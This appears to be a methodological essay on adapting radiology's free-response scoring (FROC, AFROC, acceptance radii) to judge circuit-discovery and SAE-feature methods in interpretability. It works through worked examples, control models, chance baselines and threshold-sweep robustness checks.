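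Even studies of similar images use very different margins. In *Examining the Influence of Digital Phantom Models in Virtual Imaging Trials*, observers looked for a simulated breast lesion with a radius of 1.5 mm, and the researchers added 0.5 mm to allow for clicking errors. The resulting circle has 1.8 times the area of the lesion. *Investigation of viewing procedures for interpretation of breast tomosynthesis image volumes* describes a margin of 1.5 degrees of visual angle around lesions about 1 degree across. That gives a circle with 16 times the area of the lesion, and the margin also extends through three image slices above and below. A stray mark is therefore far more likely to count as correct in the second study, although part of the difference may be justified because real lesions have less definite edges than simulated spheres.

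### Partial knowledge of the location

A strict rule can also hide that a reader knows roughly where a lesion is. Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for half a second and found that the radiologists could tell which were abnormal but could not locate the abnormality better than chance. They concluded that a first glance gives a general impression that something is wrong, but not where.

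Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, tested this claim with 12 experienced readers and 160 mammograms, half of which contained a single mass. Each image appeared for either 250 or 1,000 milliseconds. The readers then said whether they had seen a mass and clicked on its location in a blank outline of the breast. Under the strict rule, which Evans and colleagues also used, a click counted only if it was on or inside the border of the mass.

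The hardest condition used dense breasts, where masses are difficult to see, and the shorter time. When readers correctly reported a mass in this condition, 10.8% of their clicks were correct under the strict rule. Carrigan and colleagues then widened every border by a margin based on the largest mass, and the figure rose to 20.4%. They cited Haygood and colleagues for the convention, but adding the margin to the border is more generous than Haygood and colleagues' approach, which measures the radius from the centre.

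Widening the target also raised the chance level, from 4.4% to 9.1%. Accuracy was about 2.5 times chance under the strict rule and 2.2 times chance under the looser one, so the doubling in accuracy alone doesn't prove that readers knew more than the strict rule had shown. The clicks in the added margin are better evidence. Readers' clicks landed there 9.6% of the time, while random clicks would land there about 4.7% of the time, so some of the clicks that the strict rule counted as errors were probably near misses.

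Individual images support this. On one mammogram, eight of the 12 readers clicked outside the mass, but their clicks suggested they knew roughly where it was. On another, three readers clicked on a patch of normal tissue that resembled a mass, and a looser rule should not count such clicks as hits.

Scoring cannot fully explain why Carrigan and colleagues' results differ from Evans and colleagues', because Carrigan and colleagues' readers beat chance even under the strict rule. The images also differed. Evans and colleagues included architectural distortions, which disturb the pattern of breast tissue without forming a distinct mass, so their readers sometimes had no definite point to click on.

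### Two clusters of marks

Chakraborty and colleagues try to avoid choosing a radius at all. They align the images so that all the lesion centres coincide, and treat the marks as a mixture of two clusters around that point. Marks made because the reader saw the lesion form a tight cluster, and marks made for other reasons form a wide one, which falls near a lesion only by chance. Each cluster is a two-dimensional normal distribution. At distance r from the centre, its density is

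p(r, σ) = exp(−r² / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

where σ is its spread, σ₁ for the tight cluster and σ₂ for the wide one. A proportion α of the marks belongs to the tight cluster. They divide the area around the centre into rings with outer radii r₁, r₂ and so on, starting from r₀ = 0. The probability that a mark falls in ring i is

Pᵢ = α[exp(−rᵢ₋₁²/2σ₁²) − exp(−rᵢ²/2σ₁²)] + (1 − α)[exp(−rᵢ₋₁²/2σ₂²) − exp(−rᵢ²/2σ₂²)]

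If ring i contains Nᵢ marks, the log-likelihood is

log L = Σ Nᵢ log Pᵢ

A computer search finds the values of α, σ₁ and σ₂ that make this as large as possible. The researcher can then calculate the most probable number of marks from each cluster in every ring and add up the results to get a point on the FROC plot that doesn't depend on a chosen radius. The model gives only these totals and does not identify which individual marks were responses to a lesion.

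They applied the model to mammograms read by three experienced mammographers and two groups of three residents (doctors in specialist training). For the mammographers' 113 marks, α was 0.53 and the spreads were 0.14 and 3.2 degrees of visual angle. One degree is about 12 mm on a screen 70 cm away. The table compares the number of marks within several radii with the number the model attributes to seeing a lesion.

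| Readers | All marks | Within 0.25° | Within 0.5° | Within 0.75° | Within 1° | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammographers | 113 | 50 | 60 | 67 | 71 | 60 |
| More experienced residents | 104 | 36 | 42 | 49 | 52 | 42 |
| Less experienced residents | 73 | 22 | 28 | 33 | 36 | 32 |

For the mammographers and the more experienced residents, the model gives exactly the same count as a radius of 0.5 degrees. This is because a mark is equally likely to belong to either cluster at the distance

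r* = √( 2 ln[ασ₂² / ((1 − α)σ₁²)] / (1/σ₁² − 1/σ₂²) )

which is 0.50 degrees for the mammographers. Closer marks most probably belong to the tight cluster, and more distant ones to the wide cluster. In effect, the model chooses a radius from the data. It is larger for the less experienced residents, at about 0.70 degrees, because their tight cluster has a spread of 0.21 degrees. This keeps imprecise clicking from counting against readers who did see the lesion, which a fixed radius cannot do.

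The evidence that the model is correct is weak. Chakraborty and colleagues call their results preliminary because the data set is small, and none of the differences between the groups' fitted values was significant. They use a chi-squared test of fit, in which a low P value indicates a poor fit. P was 0.06 for the more experienced residents, 0.02 for the mammographers and 0.001 for the less experienced residents. They describe only the less experienced residents' fit as marginal or poor, arguing that researchers often accept values as low as 0.001. The mammographers' fit would also fail at the usual 5% level.

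The model fits worst between 0.5 and 1 degree from a lesion's centre, where the choice of radius matters most. Readers in the three groups made a total of 29 marks in that range, while the fitted model predicts about seven. The chi-squared test could easily miss this discrepancy, because rings with fewer than five expected marks must be combined with others. The model attributes 25 of the 29 marks to chance, so Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a radius of 1 degree overestimates performance.

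Many of those marks may instead have been imprecise responses to real lesions. Haygood and colleagues found that marks spread out more around larger nodules, so a mix of lesion sizes would put more marks at these distances than a single tight cluster would. A model with a separate spread for each lesion size might fit better, but its estimates would be even less certain because there are only 290 marks.

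## Applying free-response analysis to circuits and features

Free-response analysis should transfer to neural networks fairly easily, since a method that reports edges or latents produces the same kind of data as a radiologist who marks suspicious places. But no one seems to have published a free-response analysis of circuits or SAE features, so the construction below is a new proposal that nobody has tried on real results.

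The closest existing work is *Criterion M4*, part of an online set of validity criteria for mechanistic interpretability. It treats a method as a detector of attention heads and asks for an AUROC of at least 0.85. It also asks for an area under the precision–recall curve above the random baseline, which is the circuit's share of all heads (26/144 = 0.18 for IOI in GPT-2 small). A further measure is d′ (d-prime):

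d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of circuit heads that the method marks, F is the share of other heads that it marks, and z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A d′ of 2 or more counts as good. All of these measures assume that each head is simply in the circuit or outside it, so they have no use for near misses or for models that lack the circuit. Some are also lenient when the circuit is small. In the earlier 262-edge example, 8 of the 18 selected edges were wrong, yet d′ is 0.14 + 1.84 = 1.98. *Criterion M4* prefers the precision–recall area to AUROC for small circuits because AUROC has the same weakness.

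### Translating the terms

| Radiology | Circuits | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| case | a model and a task | a model or synthetic data set, with an SAE trained on it |
| lesion (site) | planted edge or head | planted feature direction |
| mark | reported edge or head | reported latent |
| rating | the method's score for it | a score that ranks the latents |
| acceptance radius | greatest distance allowed between components | lowest cosine allowed |
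| control | a model without the mechanism | a model or data set without the planted features |
| reader | a discovery method and its settings | a type of SAE and its training settings |

Two tasks on one model make two cases, but the cases are not independent. Confidence intervals should therefore be computed by resampling whole models, each with all its tasks. Jiang and Zhang (2026) make the same point about independence in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, where they count the ablation conditions in which a result holds but do not call them independent replications.

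Ratings are harder to translate. AFROC compares a site's rating in one model with the ratings of false marks in others, so scores must be comparable across models. EAP scores aren't, because they depend on how strongly each model's loss responds to a change. Replacing scores with ranks would be worse, since every model, including the controls, has an edge ranked first. Dividing each score by the total effect of corrupting the prompt also fails on controls, where that total may be close to zero. A better option might be to compare each score with the scores the same method gives on shuffled prompts in the same model.

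SAE latents come without ratings. If every latent counted as a mark, an SAE with 4,096 latents would produce 4,096 marks on every control. The researcher has to choose a rating, such as the effect of ablating the latent, and a score threshold below which a latent goes unreported. Top-k selection causes a similar problem in circuits because it returns k edges even from a model with nothing to find.

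### Which curve fits which claim

| Claim | Curve | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| The method's best guess is in the right place | LROC | one location per case, and controls |
| The method finds most sites and marks little in models without them | AFROC | any number of marks, and controls |
| The method finds most sites and makes few false marks | AFROC1 | any number of marks, few or no controls |
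| The method ranks the model's edges correctly | ordinary ROC | a complete list of candidate edges |

LROC suits someone who will act on a single location, such as an engineer choosing one head to ablate. It takes the method's highest-scoring component as the location. Guessing at random among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would give an LROC area of 1/288, or about 0.0035, so an area of 0.1 would be far above chance. But LROC uses only that top component, so it is a poor test of whether a method has found a whole circuit.

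AFROC is the natural choice for a circuit with many sites, but the weighted version is better when circuits differ greatly in size. If one case had a 1,041-edge circuit and another an 18-edge circuit, the larger would supply 98% of the sites, and the unweighted curve would hardly reflect the smaller one.

Most current benchmarks have no controls, because every model in them contains a circuit by design. Chakraborty's *Empirical plots from FROC data* recommends the weighted AFROC when diseased cases and controls are about equally common, and the weighted AFROC1 when controls are much rarer. Chakraborty expects that most machine-learning applications may fall into the second group, such as a program that searches photographs of crowds for known criminals, where few or none of the photographs may lack a target.

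Ordinary ROC analysis is enough when a researcher can list every edge, requires exact matches and has no controls. Conmy and colleagues work this way. Free-response analysis would add little to their test beyond a reason to include models without the circuit as controls.

### Two methods and eight models

Suppose four models contain two planted features each, and four other models are controls. Method A makes six marks. Five match planted features with a cosine of at least 0.95, and the sixth is a false mark on a control, rated above two of the five matches. Method B makes seven marks, each near a different planted feature, with cosines between 0.75 and 0.89. It makes at least one mark in every model with planted features and none on the controls.

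The AFROC area compares every site with every control:

AFROC area = (1 / K₁L) Σ ψ

where K₁ = 4 is the number of controls and L = 8 is the number of sites. In each comparison, ψ is 1 if the site outranks the control's highest false mark, 1/2 for a tie and 0 otherwise, and an unmarked site ties with an unmarked control. That makes 32 comparisons.

Method A has five hits and three missed features. Against each of the three unmarked controls, the hits win and the missed features tie, which gives 15 wins and 9 ties. Against the marked control, three hits win, while the other two hits and the three missed features lose. The total is 18 wins, 9 ties and 5 losses. Raising the matching threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 doesn't change these counts, because all five hits have matching scores above 0.95.

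At a threshold of 0.7, all seven of B's marks are hits, and each scores higher than all four unmarked controls. The one missed feature ties with all four. At 0.9, none of the marks is a hit, so all eight features count as missed and tie with the controls.

| Method | Matching threshold | Wins | Ties | Losses | AFROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 or 0.9 | 18 | 9 | 5 | 22.5/32 = 0.70 |
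| B | 0.7 | 28 | 4 | 0 | 30/32 = 0.94 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 16/32 = 0.50 |

B is clearly better than A at 0.7 and clearly worse at 0.9, although neither method has changed a single mark or rating.

An area of 0.50 still seems high for a method whose seven marks are all wrong. B gets this score because AFROC counts false marks only on controls, and all of B's marks are in models with planted features. A method that reports nothing would get the same score.

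AFROC1 also counts false marks in the planted models, so it compares the eight sites with all eight cases, for 64 comparisons. At a threshold of 0.9, B's missed features tie with the four controls, and these 32 ties contribute 32 × 1/2 = 16. The missed features lose all 32 comparisons with the planted models because each of those models now contains at least one false mark. B's AFROC1 area is therefore 16/64 = 0.25.

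Method A has false marks on only one of the eight cases. Against the other seven, its five hits win 35 comparisons and its three missed features tie 21, with each tie counting as half a win. Adding the three wins over the marked control gives (35 + 10.5 + 3)/64 = 0.76. A's lead at 0.9 is therefore 0.20 under AFROC and 0.51 under AFROC1.

AFROC1 seems fairer here, even though there are as many controls as planted models. A patient with a false mark gets a follow-up examination, but someone who steers a model with one of B's latents has no such safeguard and would be using a direction 27 to 41 degrees away from the planted one. Another option is to report false marks on planted models separately, alongside the AFROC area. At a threshold of 0.9, B would have 1.75 false marks per planted model and A would have none.

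B marks every planted model and no control, so it still distinguishes the two groups perfectly, and its ordinary ROC area for whole models is 1 at either matching threshold. A's area can be at most 15/16 = 0.94, because there are four planted models and only three of A's hits are rated above the false mark. An auditor who only wants to know which models contain a planted feature should prefer B, while one who wants to remove the feature should probably prefer A.

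Eight models are far too few for a real comparison. If B had made one more false mark, on a control and with the highest rating, its AFROC area at 0.7 would have fallen from 0.94 to 22.5/32 = 0.70, equal to A's.

### Distances between components

The example uses cosine to measure distance, but circuits have no equally obvious measure. Radiologists accept nearby marks because a click 5 mm from the centre of a tumour is usually a slightly inaccurate response to that tumour. That reason may not apply to networks. Marking head 2C is not an inaccurate attempt to mark head 2D, and the two heads may do unrelated work. Counting a nearby component as a match therefore requires evidence that the two components are interchangeable for the purpose in question.

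A researcher could count a marked edge as correct if it has the same source or destination as a reference edge. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) uses a related rule to compare its circuits with hand-found ones that list components but not edges. A component counts as found if the circuit keeps at least one edge that touches it. For IOI, the comparison ignores MLP blocks because the hand analysis covered only attention heads.

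These rules are very loose in a densely connected graph. In GPT-2 small, with layers numbered from 0 and one edge per connected pair, a head in layer 7 has 54 outgoing edges and a head in layer 9 has 118 incoming ones. If the reference edge connects these two heads, 54 + 118 − 1 = 171 edges would match it under the shared-endpoint rule, while only one would match exactly. The component rule is also very loose for large circuits. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a random selection of 1,000 or more of the model's 32,491 edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so a random circuit of that size would have 100% component recall.

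Another option is to accept a component within a certain number of layers of the site. Results in *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this makes more sense for whole layers than for heads. Layer outputs changed gradually with depth, so neighbouring layers had similar outputs. But on a long-context retrieval task, only a few heads in a given layer contributed much to the right answer, and many others were nearly inactive. A tolerance of one layer might therefore be reasonable for a direction in the residual stream, but for heads, even requiring the same layer could match a head that contributes to the answer with one that is nearly inactive.

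A coarse tolerance also leaves some disagreement. *Explanation Multiplicity* compares circuits from thousands of defensible versions of the same analysis. When it reduces each result to the band of layers that matters most and compares only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagree. Random circuits disagree in 38% of pairs, so the analyses agree more than chance, but not by a wide margin. If one of these analyses supplied the reference and another supplied the marks, they would often fail to match even by layer band.

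High cosines can also be misleading for components. Jiang and Zhang studied Mamba-2, a type of language model that carries a compressed state through the text instead of attending to every earlier token. A gate in each head controls how strongly a token changes that state. Specialist heads respond strongly to the marker that begins a text, while dual heads respond strongly to both that marker and line breaks. The dual heads' responses to the two kinds of token have a cosine of 0.89 to 0.90, but ablating these heads did not reproduce the effects of ablating the specialists. Matched comparison heads scored only slightly lower, at 0.82 to 0.86, so a matching threshold of 0.8 would have accepted them too.

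**Similarity of causal effect.** The most relevant distance between a mark and a site may be the difference between the effects of ablating each. Li's error for SAE latents measures this difference and also works for edges. It is the squared difference between the two changes in the model's output, divided by the squared size of the change from ablating the site.

Free-response analysis measures whether two components have the same effect, but components with the same effect can carry out different steps. If a signal passes from A to B and then from B to the output, cutting either edge stops it, so the distance between the two edges is zero. A component can also contribute to the output without showing an effect when ablated. If a backup head takes over whenever a researcher ablates the component, the output doesn't change and the distance is undefined.

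In Jiang and Zhang's results, a second set of heads that shared only 13 of its 254 members with the specialists had at least as large an effect on the model's loss. A criterion based on effect size would therefore count the second set as a match, even though almost all of its heads would be wrong by position. The effect also depended on the type of intervention. Changing the input to the heads' gates raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. A causal distance therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the intervention.

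None of these measures works well across models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) trained six small models that differed only in their random seed and found a different set of important heads in each. For one seed the important heads were in layer 0, and for another in layers 6 and 7. Each model needs its own reference, and "head 7.3" in one model is no closer to "head 7.3" in another than to any other head in that second model.

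The objection about neighbours is strong enough that exact identity should be the default matching rule for heads and edges. Free-response analysis still has advantages under that rule because it allows any number of marks and uses controls. Researchers who want a looser rule could sample pairs of components at each distance, apply the intended intervention to both components in each pair, and allow only distances at which the two give the same result in most pairs.

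### Models that can serve as controls

A control should match the planted models as closely as possible but lack the planted mechanism. The simplest control is the model before planting. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses the unmodified language model Qwen3-14B as the control for 13 versions of it from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours. It also checks that each version shows its planted behaviour, and only 7 of the 13 passed. To pass, a version had to show the behaviour more than 50% of the time on prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the unmodified model had to exceed 20 percentage points.

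Skipping this check could distort a free-response analysis considerably. Suppose the analysis assumes one site in each of the 13 models, but six of those sites don't exist, and a perfect method marks only the seven real ones. Its recall would be 7/13 = 0.54. The six missing sites would tie with the unmarked controls, so the AFROC area would be (7 + 3)/13 = 0.77. If the analysis included only the seven real sites, both figures would be 1. The six models that failed the check would not make good controls either, because a behaviour too weak to pass may still have a mechanism.

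Unmodified control models also lack any side effects of the fine-tuning that planted the behaviour, so a method that reacts only to fine-tuning would mark the planted models but not the controls. Fine-tuning the controls in the same way on harmless data would reveal this problem.

Randomized models remove much more than one mechanism. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models:

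| Version | What it lacks | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| All weights randomized | everything learned except the weights' average scale | ordinary text as input |
| All but the embeddings randomized | learned processing between input and output | learned token embeddings |
| Weights from before training | everything learned | original initial weights |
| Noise in place of token embeddings | consistent input for each token | all other trained weights |

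A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, and Heap and colleagues tested how well the description predicted where the latent fires. In many settings, randomized models scored about as well as trained ones, especially among larger models, while the version with noise as input scored near chance. But the latents seemed to differ. Those in randomized models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens and, unlike those in trained models, did not become more complex in deeper layers.

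Whether such a latent is a false mark depends on the claim. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve sparse structure already in the text. If so, a latent that fires on one word could describe the network correctly. It would be a false mark for the claim that the SAE finds computations learned in training, but not for the claim that it finds directions that represent words.

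For circuit methods, an untrained model may be too easy a control. Its logits don't favor the right name in an IOI prompt, so patching has little effect on the logit difference, and any method with a fixed score threshold will probably mark nothing. A trained model that solves the same task by a different, known mechanism would be a harder test, because it contains working components that a method could falsely mark.

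Some other random baselines are useful but do not replace control models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* compares the heads it selects with an equal number of random heads from the same model. Ablating the random heads had almost no effect on accuracy, while ablating the selected ones nearly destroyed it. This shows that the selected heads matter, but not how often the method would mark heads in a model without the mechanism. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, look for concepts in the pattern of positive and negative values in a model's activations, and report a concept only if it stands out against 100 random sets of tokens of the same size. That guards against patterns that any group of tokens would show, but all the random sets come from the same trained model. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained with frozen random parts are closer to an untrained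 radiologist. They scored 0.69 on a test of how well a few latents predict known concepts, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs, so the test barely distinguished the two.

Finally, a clean control model may contain a mechanism that nobody planted, so a mark on it could be correct. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA to detect trojans, hidden behaviours that a trigger activates. They describe "natural trojans", vulnerabilities that models develop on their own by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these just like planted ones. Before counting a mark on a clean model as false, researchers could ablate the marked component and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the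 mark implies. If it does, they should remove that model from the controls.

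## Testing whether a claim survives a change of threshold

The ranking of methods A and B reversed when the matching threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.9, so a paper that reported results at only one of those thresholds would have missed the reversal. Checking for such reversals takes little compute because researchers can rescore saved output without running the methods again.

### A check in six steps

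1. Freeze the predictions. Save every mark and its score, along with any score threshold, before comparing them with the reference mechanism.
2. List the matching rules and thresholds that someone could defend for the intended use, with a reason for each, before looking at any results.
3. Recompute the summary number, such as recall or AFROC area, for everything on the list.
4. Plot that number against the matching threshold, with one curve for each method and one for random marks.
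5. Resample whole model–task pairs with replacement, keeping tasks that share a model together. Redraw the curves each time, and use the spread to put a confidence band around each curve and around the difference between methods.
6. Report the thresholds at which two methods change places, and the share of the listed range over which the claim holds.

Freezing the predictions keeps the score threshold out of the comparison. The ranking of Tan and colleagues' five methods changed when only the score thresholds changed, so retuning the thresholds for every matching rule would mix their effect with the rule's. Retuning would also make the methods look more accurate than they are. *CAUSAL-BENCH*, an anonymous draft, simulates discovery methods on an artificial model. Its version of activation patching has an F1 of 0.83 in the main comparison, but 1.00 at the score threshold that best fits the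 planted circuit.

Resampling whole models avoids assuming that marks in the same model are independent. Sun and colleagues make that assumption for marks on the same patient, but acknowledge that earlier statisticians called it hard to justify. They also warn that bootstrap intervals for areas under FROC-type curves may lack theoretical justification, so a band based on a few models is only a rough guide.

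One method's advantage over another can hold across circuit sizes on one task but not on another. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP and EAP-IG, at every size from 1 to 200 edges, with circuits found by hand. On the year-completion task, EAP-IG had better precision and recall for both nodes and edges. On IOI, the two methods performed about equally on edges, and EAP-IG's early lead on nodes weakened at high recall. This comparison varied circuit size, but the same kind of plot works for a matching threshold.

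### How many matches to expect by chance

If a method marks k of a model's n components at random, and m of the n belong to the reference, the expected number of exact matches is

expected matches = k × m / n

In one run by Conmy and colleagues, ACDC selected nine of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, all of them among the 26 in the IOI circuit. Nine heads chosen at random would include an average of 1.6 from the circuit (9 × 26 / 144), and the probability that all nine would be in it is about 1 in 18 million. Chance can't explain this result, but ACDC missed the other 17 heads in the circuit.

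The formula gives a weaker result for ACDC in the test by Seth and colleagues, where each method marked 15 of the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks and the reference had 15 heads. Chance gives 15 × 15 / 156 = 1.4 matches. EAP had nine matches, far more than chance, but ACDC had only two, and a random selection would match at least that many about 44% of the time. Against the full list of 26 heads, ACDC had at least six matches, compared with 2.5 expected by chance.

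A method that marks most of the model can also achieve high recall by chance. One simulated method in *CAUSAL-BENCH* marked 16 of 20 components and found all five components of the planted circuit. A random selection of 16 would find four of the five on average, and all five 28% of the time.

Looser matching rules rarely have such a simple formula, but a permutation test works for any of them. The researcher moves the marks to random components, applies the complete matching rule, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The p-value is the share of random placements that score at least as well as the real marks. The invented four-layer model from the start is small enough that the researcher can check all 4,368 ways of choosing five of its 16 heads.

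| Rule | Sites found | Expected by chance | Chance of doing at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact head | 2 of 4 | 1.25 | 37% |
| Same layer | 4 of 4 | 2.37 | 8% |

Even the perfect recall under the same-layer rule would not pass the usual 5% test.

The recall expected by chance can rise steeply as a matching rule loosens. Under the shared-endpoint rule, 171 of the 11,611 edges in GPT-2 small would match a reference edge from a head in layer 7 to a head in layer 9. A random set of 100 edges would contain at least one of those 171 edges 77% of the time, but would contain the exact edge only 0.9% of the time. Recall of 0.8 under that rule would therefore be poor evidence that a method had found the right edges.

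The random marks should resemble the real ones except in location. If a method marks only heads, the random marks should be heads too. If it tends to mark whole layers, as ACDC did with layer 10, random whole layers make a fairer comparison. For SAE features, random directions in the same number of dimensions give the chance curve.

### A detector rescored at five radii

*MDF-Det* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a published example from object detection, presents a program that finds moving vehicles in aerial images of whole cities. A vehicle is only about 9 × 18 pixels, and a detection normally counts as correct if it is within 20 pixels of the true location. The researchers rescored the same detections at radii from 5 to 25 pixels, matching each vehicle to at most one detection.

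| Radius (pixels) | Area of circle (smallest = 1) | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.941 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.909 | 0.874 | 0.948 |
| 15 | 9 | 0.913 | 0.879 | 0.950 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.914 | 0.879 | 0.952 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.917 | 0.883 | 0.954 |

Increasing the matching radius from 5 to 25 pixels makes the circle's area 25 times larger but raises F1 by only 0.017. About 98% of the vehicles that the program found at 25 pixels already counted as found at 5, so little of the score comes from using a large radius.

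The paper doesn't include a chance curve, but we can estimate one. Each frame has about 2,000 vehicles in 315 million pixels, so a random mark would fall within 5 pixels of a vehicle about 0.05% of the time and within 25 pixels about 1.2% of the time. Random marks confined to roads would land near vehicles more often, though probably still far less often than the program's marks.

Li and colleagues rescored only their own program, so its flat curve doesn't show that it beats its rivals at every radius. But the published scores partly settle whether it does. The program's F1 of 0.914 at 20 pixels equals its score in one of the six test regions, which suggests that the sweep used that region. Two rival programs, ClusterNet and HM-Net, scored 0.901 and 0.893 there at 20 pixels. With fixed detections, shrinking the radius can only remove matches, so neither rival could score higher than this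 at a smaller radius.

MDF-Det must therefore beat HM-Net at every radius from 5 to 20 pixels, and ClusterNet from 10 to 20 pixels, because MDF-Det's lowest score is 0.900. At 5 pixels, ClusterNet would be ahead only if its score fell by less than 0.001, and at 25 pixels either rival might have caught up. The lead over HM-Net thus holds over at least 75% of the tested range. This percentage is not a probability, and it falls to 63% if the range is measured by the circle's area instead of its radius.

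The confidence interval for the lead over HM-Net depends on the unit of resampling. Li and colleagues resampled blocks of 20 consecutive frames, because neighbouring frames are similar, and estimated a lead of 0.083 with a 95% interval from 0.077 to 0.089. But the lead varies from 0.014 to 0.089 across the six regions, with a mean of 0.046. Treating the regions as the sample gives a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.08, more than five times as wide. The wider interval is the relevant one for someone who wants to use the program in a new place.

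### One threshold, an average or the whole curve

Researchers can report a single matching threshold that they fixed in advance, an average over several thresholds, or the whole curve.

Object detection moved from scoring at a single threshold towards averaging over several. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) reports that older benchmarks computed average precision at an IoU of 0.5. COCO, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, instead averages it over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which gives more weight to accurate boxes. The older measure remained in use. In *YOLOv3*, Redmon and Farhadi report an average precision of 57.9 for their detector at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 57.5 for a slower rival, but this small lead does not show which detector draws more accurate boxes.

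An average across thresholds can hide just as much. Detectors C and D both average 0.6 if C has an average precision of 0.6 at all ten thresholds, while D has 0.9 at the five thresholds up to 0.70 and 0.3 at the five from 0.75.

| Report | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| IoU of 0.50 only | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| IoU of 0.75 only | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average, 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average, 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
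| Average, 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The detectors look identical by COCO average, although D is much better at rough localization and much worse at precise localization. Changing the endpoints of the threshold range can put either one ahead. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) makes the related argument that at any single threshold, a perfect box scores no higher than one that barely passes, and that averaging over thresholds reflects box quality so indirectly that the final number doesn't show which kind of error lowered it.

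The whole curve would show that C and D switch order between 0.70 and 0.75. But readers, and the researchers themselves, could still quote whichever point they like. The curve also covers only one matching rule and one unit of comparison, so we can't infer anything about edges from a flat curve for heads.

I think it's best to fix a threshold in advance for the main claim and also report the full curve of results across thresholds. The fixed threshold commits the researcher to a particular use, and the curve lets someone with another use look up the relevant result. An average over thresholds is convenient for a leaderboard that ranks by one number, but people use a circuit or feature at a specific threshold.

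### Which thresholds belong in the sweep

Statisticians have a general version of this check called multiverse analysis, which repeats a study under every reasonable combination of analytic choices, such as which data to exclude and which model to fit. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a closely related method in *Specification Curve* that sorts the resulting estimates by size and shows which choices produced each one. They applied it to a published finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 reasonable analyses, most gave an estimate in the predicted direction, but only 37 of those estimates were statistically significant.

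They also test all the analyses together. They shuffle the hurricanes' names, which removes any real link with deaths, rerun all 1,728 analyses, and repeat this many times to see what results chance alone would produce. A researcher can test a sweep of matching thresholds the same way, by moving the marks at random many times and recomputing the whole curve each time. The researcher then compares the real curve's greatest height above the chance curve with the greatest heights of the random curves. Picking the best threshold afterwards gives no unfair advantage, because the best threshold is also picked for each random curve.

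A sweep can also make a sound claim look fragile if it includes unjustified options. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) shows how quickly the share of fully justified combinations shrinks as such options are added. If an analysis has five choices with two options each, and only one option per choice is justified, 1 in 32 combinations (3%) is fully justified. With three options per choice, and still only one justified, the share falls to 1 in 243 (0.4%).

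Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a dispute in which this objection mattered. An analysis with 3.6 billion combinations seemed to show that political science findings are not robust. A critic replied that many of the combinations violated basic statistical assumptions, and that the estimates became more stable when those combinations were excluded. Linde and colleagues argue that estimates mean little without the choices behind them, and that the most frequent estimate in a multiverse is no more likely to be correct than any other.

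Including unreasonably low matching thresholds in a robustness test can make a claim look weaker than it is. Suppose that a claim about SAE features holds at six of the ten cosine thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Adding the nine thresholds from 0.05 to 0.45, where the claim fails, would lower its success rate from 60% to 32%, even though a cosine of 0.05 is far too low to treat two directions as the same feature. *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, from Daniel Nettle's online textbook, states that there is no interest in showing that hundreds of bad specifications fail.

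Researchers can also make a claim survive by dropping the thresholds it fails, so the list of thresholds has to be fixed before the results are known. Two limits on that list don't depend on how well any method performs. A threshold is too loose if random marks would match most of the sites, and too strict if a second expert's version of the reference would fail it. For chest X-rays, an IoU threshold of 0.75 is too strict because many radiologists' outlines would fail it.

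Between those limits, Del Giudice and Gangestad's three types of decision are a useful guide:

- If two options are practically equivalent, either will do. The two nodule rules based on centres gave almost the same mean recall, so counting them as two separate confirmations would exaggerate the support for a claim.
- If one option is clearly better, the others should stay out. Li's algebra shows that two SAE latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't pass the ablation test at the layer of the intervention, so 0.7 has no place in a sweep for that claim.
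- If nobody knows which option is better, the sweep is exploratory. This is probably the usual situation for steering with SAE features.

When a claim fails somewhere in a defensible range, identifying the choice that made it fail is more useful than only counting the failures. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that few of the analyses it tried reproduced an earlier study's outcome, and traced much of the variation to how the analysis modelled time.

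### When the method itself gives different answers

The tests above all rescore the same marks. Running a discovery method again on different prompts can change the marks, and no matching rule will remove that variation.

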